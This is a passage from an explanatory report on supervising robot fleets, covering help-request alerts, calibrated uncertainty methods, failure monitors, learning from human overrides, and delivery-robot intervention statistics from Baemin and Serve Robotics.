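The real-world test took place outdoors with a Spot robot and 20 people, most of them novices. Each person supervised three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. In each session, they also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected, much as the supervisors in the search trials did.

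| Measure (average per session) | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| NASA-TLX | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 19% more ground than without alerts and 14% more than with fixed thresholds. The supervisors reported a significantly lower workload than in either of the other sessions. The differences in recovery time and trust were not significant.

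The main improvement with the learned policy was that fewer alerts were unsuccessful. Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session with the fixed thresholds, compared with seven successful and four unsuccessful with the learned policy. Even an unsuccessful alert briefly takes the supervisor away from the pictures.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed thresholds scored slightly higher on trust, if the difference is real, because those alerts came when the robot had visibly stopped. Participants said they looked for such signs themselves. An alert from a robot that still seems to be moving normally is harder to understand, and the message did not explain the alert.

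This is good evidence that alerts help a busy person supervise one robot. People could also watch the map in all three sessions, so the study did not test alerts against watching. It also does not show that alerts would work for a team. Under the learned policy, one robot sent an alert about every 56 seconds, so four such robots would send one about every 14 seconds, which is barely longer than the average recovery. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem of several robots competing for one person's attention to future work.

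### Asking when several options seem right

A robot can also ask for help before it makes a mistake, if its software can detect that it is unsure what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), the usual starting point for this work, introduced a method named KnowNo. In one of its examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

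KnowNo has a language model list possible next steps, including "something not listed", and give each a confidence score. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the scores need calibrating. Suppose engineers want the right step to be among the robot's candidates 85% of the time, and have 99 practice scenarios with known answers. They rank the scores the model gave to the right answers from highest to lowest and take the 85th, say 0.30, as the cut-off.

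In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.30. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.40, both remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. If they get 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead. Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. The 85% guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, as long as the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the practice ones.

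With a worse language model, the robot has to ask for help more often to meet the guarantee. In a set of kitchen tasks, it needed help in 67% of cases with one language model and 86% with another. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo cut requests by 10 to 24% compared with simpler methods, but in a food-sorting task with several steps, the robot still needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

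The promise covers only the robot's choice of step. With help, the kitchen robot chose a right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The calculation also assumes that the person always gives the right answer, and the school-bus case in Austin shows that this assumption is unsafe.

### Requests that take the robot's own ability into account

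*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) extends this approach to cases where the robot may be unable to do what the person wants. The robot arm generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the results in words and judges which ones fit the instruction, with "none of the above" always an option.

Calibration then works as in KnowNo, with three possible outcomes. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm. Separating questions from takeovers saves effort, because answering "left or right?" takes much less time than steering.

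The model that judged the options was overconfident at first. If all ten movements put a block in the right-hand hole, it tended to approve them, even when the person had asked for the hole on their dominant side and might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduced this error by having the model first list what the person might mean and how likely each was.

They compared their robot with one that a person watched and corrected at will, and with one that asked for help whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. The table gives the share of time steps in which a person had to intervene.

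| Task | Person watches | Networks disagree | Calibrated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| Put a block in a hole | 6% | 26% | 5% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 20% | 27% | 5.8% |

The comparison understates the time a person spends under both approaches. It counts a question as a single step of intervention, although reading and answering one takes longer, and it leaves out the time spent watching. For someone with other work to do, watching probably takes far more time than answering, so the advantage of calibrated requests may be larger than the table shows. The poor result for disagreeing networks suggests that a robot can be uncertain about its exact movement without needing help, since there are often several good ways to grasp a cup.

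The most recent method sets the threshold for requesting help by counting failed tasks. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate how far a robot arm's next action would differ from an expert's. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the expert supplies the action. They tried many thresholds on practice tasks and kept those with so few failures that luck was an unlikely explanation. For example, if the user accepts a 20% failure rate, 50 practice tasks at that rate would produce about ten failures on average, and three or fewer would occur by luck about 0.6% of the time. Among the thresholds that pass this test, the method uses the one with the fewest requests.

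The arm met its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but some of the targets were low. On the longest tasks, one model had a target of 40% and succeeded 42.7% of the time, up from 34.2% without help, while the expert supplied two thirds of the actions. Averaged over all tasks, the same model succeeded 72.0% of the time with well-chosen requests and 65.5% with equally many requests at random moments, so timing clearly matters. The expert in these tests was another trained program, which, unlike a person, responds instantly and doesn't get tired. It supplied half the actions on average. A person who had to do that would be close to driving the robot by joystick, and could not do it for a team.

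Liu and colleagues also found that the right threshold shifted whenever the robot's stored examples changed, so engineers have to recalibrate it with fresh tasks each time. A threshold is valid only for the robot and the kind of task used to calibrate it.

### Mistakes that set off no alarm

Every alert described so far depends on choices engineers made in advance, such as which signs to measure, which runs to learn from and where to set the threshold. The reason to have a supervisor is to handle situations the engineers did not foresee, but an alert may fail in those same situations. Whether it does depends largely on how the problem shows up.

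The strongest argument for simple progress alerts is that they can catch some failures the engineers did not foresee. A robot that halts, circles or gets caught on a fence stops enlarging its map, and nearly all failures of this kind show the same sign.

A robot that makes a confident mistake shows no such sign. It keeps moving towards the wrong result, and its software registers no delay or uncertainty. MARBLE's robots explored normally as they passed objects that their detectors had missed. If a car's software mistakes a school bus for an ordinary parked vehicle, nothing triggers a question to its remote staff.

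Robots that learn from demonstrations add a category between these two. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes erratic failures from steady ones. These robots plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan goes left round an obstacle and the next goes right, the robot is behaving erratically. A monitoring program adds up these differences and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs.

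A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place passes this check, because its plans are consistent with one another. To detect these failures, Agia and colleagues gave a vision-language model a video of the robot, a description of the task and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. The model took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a slow mistake but not for a fall. Together the two monitors detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either did alone.

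The researchers caused those failures by making modest changes to the size, shape or position of objects. The changes were new to the monitors but of kinds the researchers had thought of. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), 50 successful runs set the limit for each simulated task and ten set it for the real one. Ten is very few, since even if the limit were the highest score among ten successful runs, the next successful run would exceed it about one time in 11.

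Additional successful runs would make false alarms rarer, and there is a mathematically proven limit on how often false alarms occur. There is no proven limit on missed failures, because proving one would require a representative sample of future failures, which nobody has for unforeseen situations.

Reducing false alarms can also make a robot more likely to stay silent when it needs help. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a method that raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the robot's possible actions are widely scattered. They require both signs because robots often cope well with unfamiliar scenes, so unfamiliarity alone would set off too many alarms. But a robot that meets something entirely new and confidently does the wrong thing shows only the first sign, so the method raises no alarm.

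The methods therefore differ in what they can miss:

| Method | Failures it catches best | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed progress thresholds | halts, driving in circles | a wrong action that still makes progress |
| Learned alert policy | lost progress where help has worked before | the same, and trouble unlike its training runs |
| Calibrated choice of plan | unclear instructions | a confident wrong choice, a badly executed plan |
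| Comparison of successive plans | erratic movement | steady mistakes |
| Unfamiliar scene plus scattered actions | hesitation in a new situation | confident action in a new situation |
| Vision-language model watching video | steady failure at a known task | sudden or hard-to-see failures |

The last method comes closest to catching confident mistakes, because it compares the robot's behaviour with the purpose of the task instead of relying on the robot's own uncertainty estimate. It still needs a description of success, which is easy to give for closing a box but much harder for a search, where nobody knows how many objects there are to find. The model making the comparison can also be confidently wrong, as Yuan and colleagues' model for judging movements was at first.

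### What the person does while the alarm is silent

Supervisors who receive alerts will probably watch less. Participants in the Spot study told Jiang and colleagues that alerts reduced their need to monitor the robot constantly. That is much of the benefit of alerts, but it also makes supervisors less likely to notice a failure that doesn't trigger one.

Suppose a supervisor without alerts notices 60% of failures of every kind. Engineers then add an alarm that catches 90% of the failures they foresaw and none of the others. The supervisor comes to rely on it and notices only 20% of the failures it misses. The team now detects 92% of foreseen failures but only 20% of unforeseen ones. If nine failures in ten are foreseen, overall detection rises from 60% to about 85%. The alarm looks like a clear success even though the supervisor now catches only a third as many unforeseen failures, which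 were the reason for having a supervisor.

With these invented figures, the alarm does more harm than good once unforeseen failures exceed 44% of all failures. That share rises as engineers fix known failures, so an alarm that was useful at first can become harmful as the robot improves. No experiment described here measured this effect for robot teams. Jiang and colleagues could not test for it because their logs did not allow them to compare alerts by type of failure.

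Some alarms do not depend on the robot recognising its own trouble. Under CSIRO's curfew, for example, a robot's failure to return served as a warning, whatever the cause. This matters most beyond radio range, where a robot cannot send an alert. A supervisor can also check at set times on robots that have reported nothing wrong, and consider whether the map makes sense. One of the Brisbane supervisors realised only near the end of a run that the team had missed a whole branch of the course. None of his robots had been stuck there, so a progress alert would not have revealed the omission.

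## Will learning from overrides make the supervisor unnecessary?

Engineers tune a robot before it goes out, but it can also learn afterwards from the people who override it. This is a serious objection to relying on a supervisor permanently. If the fleet keeps learning, nobody has to foresee a situation, because once one robot has met it and one person has dealt with it, every robot can use the solution. Any gap left by tuning would then be temporary.

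Large fleets also meet rare events often. Suppose a robot runs into a particular kind of trouble once in 1,000 days of work. A search team that sends out four robots on ten days a year will meet it about once in 25 years, while a fleet of 2,000 delivery robots working every day will meet it about twice a day. If the software generalises, a correction made beside a parked moped may also help with a bicycle or a fallen branch.

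Companies that run such fleets make this argument. Zach Rash, chief executive of the delivery company Coco Robotics, said that "every mile our robots have driven has made the whole fleet smarter", and that learning from people had helped with every unusual case.

### From an override to a new policy

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a moped parked across the pavement. Its policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into movements, makes it stop. A supervisor takes over and steers it through the gap beside the wall. Meanwhile, the software records the sensor readings at each moment, s, together with the person's command, a. At ten commands a second, a 20-second override produces 200 pairs, which the software adds to the company's existing data, D:

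D ← D ∪ {(s₁, a₁), …, (s₂₀₀, a₂₀₀)}

The engineers then retrain the policy on the larger set to match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and send the new version to every robot.

The idea of learning from overrides goes back to DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It addresses a weakness of robots that only copy demonstrations. An expert who drives well rarely gets into trouble, so the demonstrations seldom show how to get out of it. Suppose a trip takes 1,000 decisions and the policy makes a mistake once in 10,000, so about one trip in ten contains a mistake. If the robot never recovers, each mistake spoils 500 later decisions on average, or about 50 per trip across all trips. If it recovers at once, only the mistake itself is bad, and the average is 0.1 per trip. Corrections are valuable because they show the robot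 how to recover from situations its own mistakes have led to.

Corrections are also scarce. If the company already has two million ordinary decisions, the 200 from the moped make up 0.01% of the data, and the retrained policy may barely change. To address this, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues in 2020 gave the corrections as much total weight in training as all the other data.

A robot can learn from an override even without the person's commands, because the override suggests that the robot had just done something wrong. Gregory Kahn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine used this signal in 2021 to train a robot on pavements. It learned to predict which movements would lead a person to take over, and avoided them.

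However, none of these records contains the person's reasons. MARBLE's supervisor drove a robot into the fog in the 2021 final partly because the robot had little else left to explore. A policy that learned only from the camera images and the joystick would learn to enter fog at any time, even early in a mission. Engineers could add the state of the mission to the recorded data, but they would first have to work out that it mattered.

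### Many robots and few people

In a fleet, the supervisors' time limits how much the robots can learn. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied how to divide a few people among many robots that share one policy. A person who steers a robot produces training data, but a "hard reset", such as picking up a robot that has fallen over, gets it working again without adding any data.

The method gives every robot a priority score and sends free people to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is free. The version that did best puts robots that cannot continue without a reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, and then robots that a separate network predicts will soon need a reset. To measure uncertainty, the software trains several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and checks how far they disagree.

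The order is different at the start, as this example for one free supervisor shows:

| Robot | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on its side | no help | first |
| Copies of its policy disagree | first | second |
| Likely to fall soon | second | third |
| Walking normally | no help | no help |

Leaving a fallen robot on the ground makes sense early on, because a robot with a poor policy would soon fall again. The person can do more good by steering another robot and improving the policy for all of them.

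Hoque and colleagues judged each method by its return on human effort:

return = (people / robots) × successes / (1 + human time)

They measured human time in units of 100 time steps. If 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 5,000 tasks and use 500 units of human time, the return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 501, or about 1. If the robots then complete another 5,000 tasks with only 100 more units, the return rises to about 1.7. A rising return therefore means that the robots are completing more tasks for each unit of human time.

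In simulation, 100 robots learned to walk on two legs, walk on four legs, or turn a cube in a robot hand. In all three cases, the best ranking led to more completed tasks than any alternative, and up to 8.8 times the return on human effort. The return rose over time, so the robots did learn to need less help. However, the hand dropped the cube more often under the best ranking, apparently because the task was so hard that every prompt reset gave it another chance to fail.

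The ten "humans" in these simulations were trained programs that moved from robot to robot instantly, always understood the situation and all followed the same well-trained policy. Hoque and colleagues also tested two people helping four real robot arms push a block. The same ranking performed best, but only by a small margin. They suggest that uncertainty was a worse guide with real people because people may choose any of several equally good pushes.

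Real supervisors also make mistakes, and a fleet that learns from overrides can learn those too. In Austin, a remote agent wrongly told one Waymo that a school bus had no active signals. If a company trained its fleet on such answers without checking them, one person's mistake could affect every car it runs. Novices in the trial of simulated tunnel robots sometimes made exploration worse, so it would be sensible to check whether an override helped before using it for training.

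### Large models and their corrections

Robots have since begun to learn from much larger models. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the shift to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also processes images and had been trained to produce robot movements directly. Such a model has broad knowledge from its earlier training, so a few corrections might achieve more than they would with a policy trained only on pavements.

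In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described Recap, a way to train a model of this kind on corrections. The robot first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task, and people take over when it goes wrong. A second network estimates whether each action brought the task closer to completion. The model trains on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and in use it produces only good ones. On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled completions per hour and roughly halved failures. The robot could also learn from its own attempts, which reduces its dependence on people. But Recap labels every human correction as good, so it depends on those corrections being right.

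FlowPilot applies similar ideas to pavement navigation. Its developers found that training a policy on data from many different robots helps it in new places but can make it less precise on any one robot, since cameras and wheels differ slightly. To correct this, they added a stage of preference learning, in which the policy learns which of two possible actions people prefer. PulseAugur's *New AI Policy Enhances Sidewalk Navigation with Human Preference Learning* reports that FlowPilot completed more of its routes and needed fewer interventions, both in simulation and on real pavements. Corrections clearly improve robots, but how far they reduce the need for people has to be measured in fleets that deliver to customers every day.

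### What 0.8% of 7,000 kilometres means

The best recent figures come from Seoul, where Woowa Brothers runs delivery robots for its food delivery platform, Baemin. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, compares the service today with its launch in February 2025:

| Measure | At launch | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 4 | more than 20 |
| Distance per month (km) | 56 | more than 7,000 |
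| Delivery radius (km) | 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| Interventions per delivery | – | about an eighth of the launch figure |
| Robots per supervisor | 2 or 3 | more than 20 |

The robots now drive 7,000 kilometres a month, 99.2% of it without a person. The remaining 56 kilometres amount to less than two kilometres a day across the fleet, or under 100 metres a day per robot. At launch, the whole fleet drove 56 kilometres a month in total.

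That is little driving, but it could be many interventions. The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month, and the number of interventions depends on how far the robot goes during each one:

| Average distance under human control | Interventions per month | One every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 56 | 7.5 hours |
| 100 m | 560 | 45 minutes |
| 10 m | 5,600 | 4.5 minutes |

A person who only tells a waiting robot that it may cross adds nothing to the distance at all.

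The headline of Lee's article also presents a share of distance as a share of journeys, which is a very different measure. On a two-kilometre trip, 0.8% of the distance is 16 metres. If a typical override lasts 20 metres, trips will average 0.8 overrides each, and if the overrides fall at random, only about 45% of trips will need no help (e⁻⁰·⁸ ≈ 0.45). If a typical override lasts 160 metres, about 90% of trips will need no help.

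Interventions per delivery fell to an eighth of their earlier level, which is better evidence of progress, and they fell while trips were getting longer. The average distance per order rose 17% between March 2025 and October 2026, but the time from dispatch to pickup fell 17%.

But the fleet probably needs more help than it did at launch. The distance it drives has grown 125-fold and trips are 17% longer, so it makes about 107 times as many deliveries. Each delivery needs an eighth as many interventions on average, so the monthly total is about 13 times as high. The fleet has only about five times as many robots, so each robot gets help two to three times as often per month, because it drives much more.

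Fewer interventions alone are therefore unlikely to explain how one person can oversee 20 robots. Lee reports that the company credits a change in its monitoring system. Supervisors used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task only when a robot needs help. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, puts the number of robots per person at more than ten by April 2026. Reorganising the supervisor's work produced part of that gain in fan-out, and it also creates a risk that nobody will notice a robot that needs help but raises no alert.

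The robots have learned too. The head of the company's robotics laboratory told Lee that data from daily deliveries had made it possible to transfer decisions from people to the system step by step. The robots also record roadworks and other changes, which the company uses to update its maps. Its published figures do not separate the effect of better maps from that of a better policy, or show how much overrides contributed to either.

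### A third fewer interventions

Serve Robotics, an American company, has a far larger fleet of more than 2,000 robots, according to *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026). In December 2026 the company announced a "Shared-Space Foundation Model", which replaces hand-written navigation rules with one learned policy that uses lidar and cameras. Rojas reports that the model's early rollout cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places.

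If supervisors' work falls in proportion to interventions, cutting interventions by a third would let each person oversee one and a half times as many robots. That is useful, but two-thirds of the work would remain. The public record also gives no rate of remote assistance for Serve's deliveries, according to BTW Media, so the cut could be from three interventions per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two per hundred.

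The higher speed may cancel some of the benefit to supervisors. Suppose the one-third cut applies to interventions per kilometre, and robots in a crowded street now drive 50% faster. The supervisor then has to intervene as many times per hour there as before (2/3 × 1.5 = 1), although the company gets more deliveries out of each robot.

In January 2022, Serve Robotics announced that its newest robots were "able to operate routinely without human intervention". Nearly five years later, trained remote operators still stand by. The company also offers other firms its connection technology, Serve Link, which combines mobile, Wi-Fi and satellite networks to keep vehicles in touch with remote computers and human operators (Scott, 2026). It sees a market for Serve Link in construction, mining and trucking. Serve expects revenue of $12 million in 2026 against adjusted operating expenses of $150 million,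 so it has a strong financial reason to do without supervisors if it can.

### New streets and first encounters

A company's average can improve while its robots meet more and more situations that nobody prepared them for. The following figures are invented:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1 | 5 |
| Distance (km) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Interventions of a familiar kind | 950 | 1,600 |
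| Interventions of a new kind | 50 | 400 |
| Interventions per 100 km | 10 | 2 |

The company could truthfully announce that interventions per kilometre had fallen by 80%. Nearly all of that fall comes from familiar problems, which retraining removes best. New kinds of problem have barely become rarer per kilometre, but their total number has risen eightfold to 400, and they make up 20% of the supervisors' cases instead of 5%. The fleet can learn from each of these only after it has happened once, and somebody or something has to handle that first occurrence.

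Growing fleets keep meeting new situations because they keep moving into new places. Data from old streets are also less useful for predicting what happens on new ones, as with the Good-Turing estimate. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, reports a talk in which Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun described robots confused by baby goats and others that struggled after a move from Los Angeles to Miami Beach. Scott puts the fleet in more than 150 neighbourhoods across 20 cities, with more being added. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports its arrival in three more neighbourhoods in December 2026.

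Baemin plans a bigger change for its robots in 2027, when they are due to start delivering to apartment doors, which will involve lifts and corridors (Lim, 2026, *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*). Lifts won't be wholly new to its engineers, because the company has run trials in apartment complexes, offices and airports since it started its robot project in 2017. But the 99.2% comes from the streets around one shop, so it doesn't show how often a robot will need help indoors.

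The companies hope that learned navigation will make new places less of a problem. When Serve Robotics bought the startup Vayu Robotics in 2025, it expected the combined technology to speed up its entry into new areas. This could well work, because pavements in Chicago and Los Angeles have much in common, and a policy trained on both should do better in a third city than one trained on either alone. One test would be to compare interventions per kilometre during the first month in each new city. If the tenth city started with far fewer than the second, the robots would be getting better at situations they had not met before, not just repeated ones. Neither company's headline figures include that comparison.

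Search teams have less to gain from fleet learning. Each disaster site is new, missions are few, and a robot can't wait for engineers to retrain its policy partway through an hour-long mission underground. The supervisor has to handle a new problem during the mission in which it first occurs, and it may never occur again.

### A general model in the supervisor's chair

An AI model with broad enough knowledge might handle first encounters without correction, but it would also have to be very reliable to work without a supervisor.

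Suppose a robot running such a model packs car parts on a production line, handles 120 an hour and succeeds with 96% of them. It fails about five times an hour. To fail only once in an eight-hour shift, it would need a success rate of 99.9%. Engineers also know a production line well in advance, so even a perfect shift there would be little evidence of how the robot would handle surprises.

Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents a model that, according to the company, can control robots that are new to it, on new tasks and in new places. If that proves reliable outside the company's own demonstrations, it will considerably weaken the argument from first encounters, because a new situation would not necessarily cause the robot trouble.

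A company could also leave a robot's policy unchanged and have a general model answer the robot's requests for help. Some evidence suggests this could work. In one simulated test, GPT-4o chose better planner settings than an expert's rules did. McDonald and Yu, two engineers who work on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot, turned to general models trained on images because many factory hazards are hard to predict. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams judged the results astonishingly good after five iterations.

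A big advantage of an AI supervisor over a person is that a company could run many copies of it at once. When a power cut makes hundreds of robotaxis request help at the same time, hundreds of copies could answer them all within seconds. An AI supervisor also would not get bored on a quiet shift.

But the painting took five iterations, and a robot in the middle of a road gets only one attempt. Supervising also takes more than controlling an arm well, because the model has to recognise from a few pictures that the usual rule doesn't apply, and it has to be right in cases that the robot's own software has just failed to handle. Suppose that software mishandles one situation in 100, and the AI supervisor misjudges one in 20. If their errors were independent, both would fail in one situation in 2,000. If the supervisor misjudges half of the situations that the robot mishandles, because both learned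 from similar data, both fail in one in 200. People share errors too, as when an agent and several human drivers all misjudged the same school bus. But a person's knowledge comes from a different source than the robot's, which probably makes shared errors less common.

A company could test whether a general model could do the supervisor's job by giving it requests that staff have already answered, then comparing both sets of decisions with what happened next. The test would be fairly cheap and quite safe. No fleet operator appears to have published one, so the case for an AI supervisor rests for now on how general models perform in other tasks.

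Engineers may also want to keep the authority to stop a robot separate from the model that plans its movements. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando, 2026) argues that a single large model cannot meet the limits on delay, energy and safety that real robots face. It proposes splitting the work between the robot, nearby computers and the cloud, with separate authority over safety. A large model in the cloud could then advise a stopped robot, but it would be too slow and too far away to trigger the stop.

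### Stopping instead of asking

The simplest substitute for a supervisor is a safe stop, perhaps after the robot has tried milder measures. According to FieldAI's *Field Foundation Models*, the company's robots respond to uncertainty about an obstacle by slowing down, taking another route or gathering more information. Trying these measures first is sensible because a second look from a different angle often resolves the uncertainty without anyone's help. This approach depends on the robot recognising that it is uncertain, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes.

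Stopping is also not always harmless, even for a small robot at walking speed. Rojas describes a widely viewed video from Los Angeles in which a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve said nobody had been driving it remotely. The system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in the man's path.

When a robot stops and cannot restart, other people often end up doing the supervisor's job. Rojas cites researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots and found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck one. In the Fleet-DAgger simulations, a robot that needed a reset would have stayed idle indefinitely if no human had reset it.

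Companies could send their own staff to collect halted robots, but that takes much longer than helping remotely. Suppose a remote supervisor needs one minute to free a robot and a worker with a van needs 40 minutes. A company that gave up remote help would then spend more on labour unless at least 39 in every 40 halted robots could get going again by themselves.
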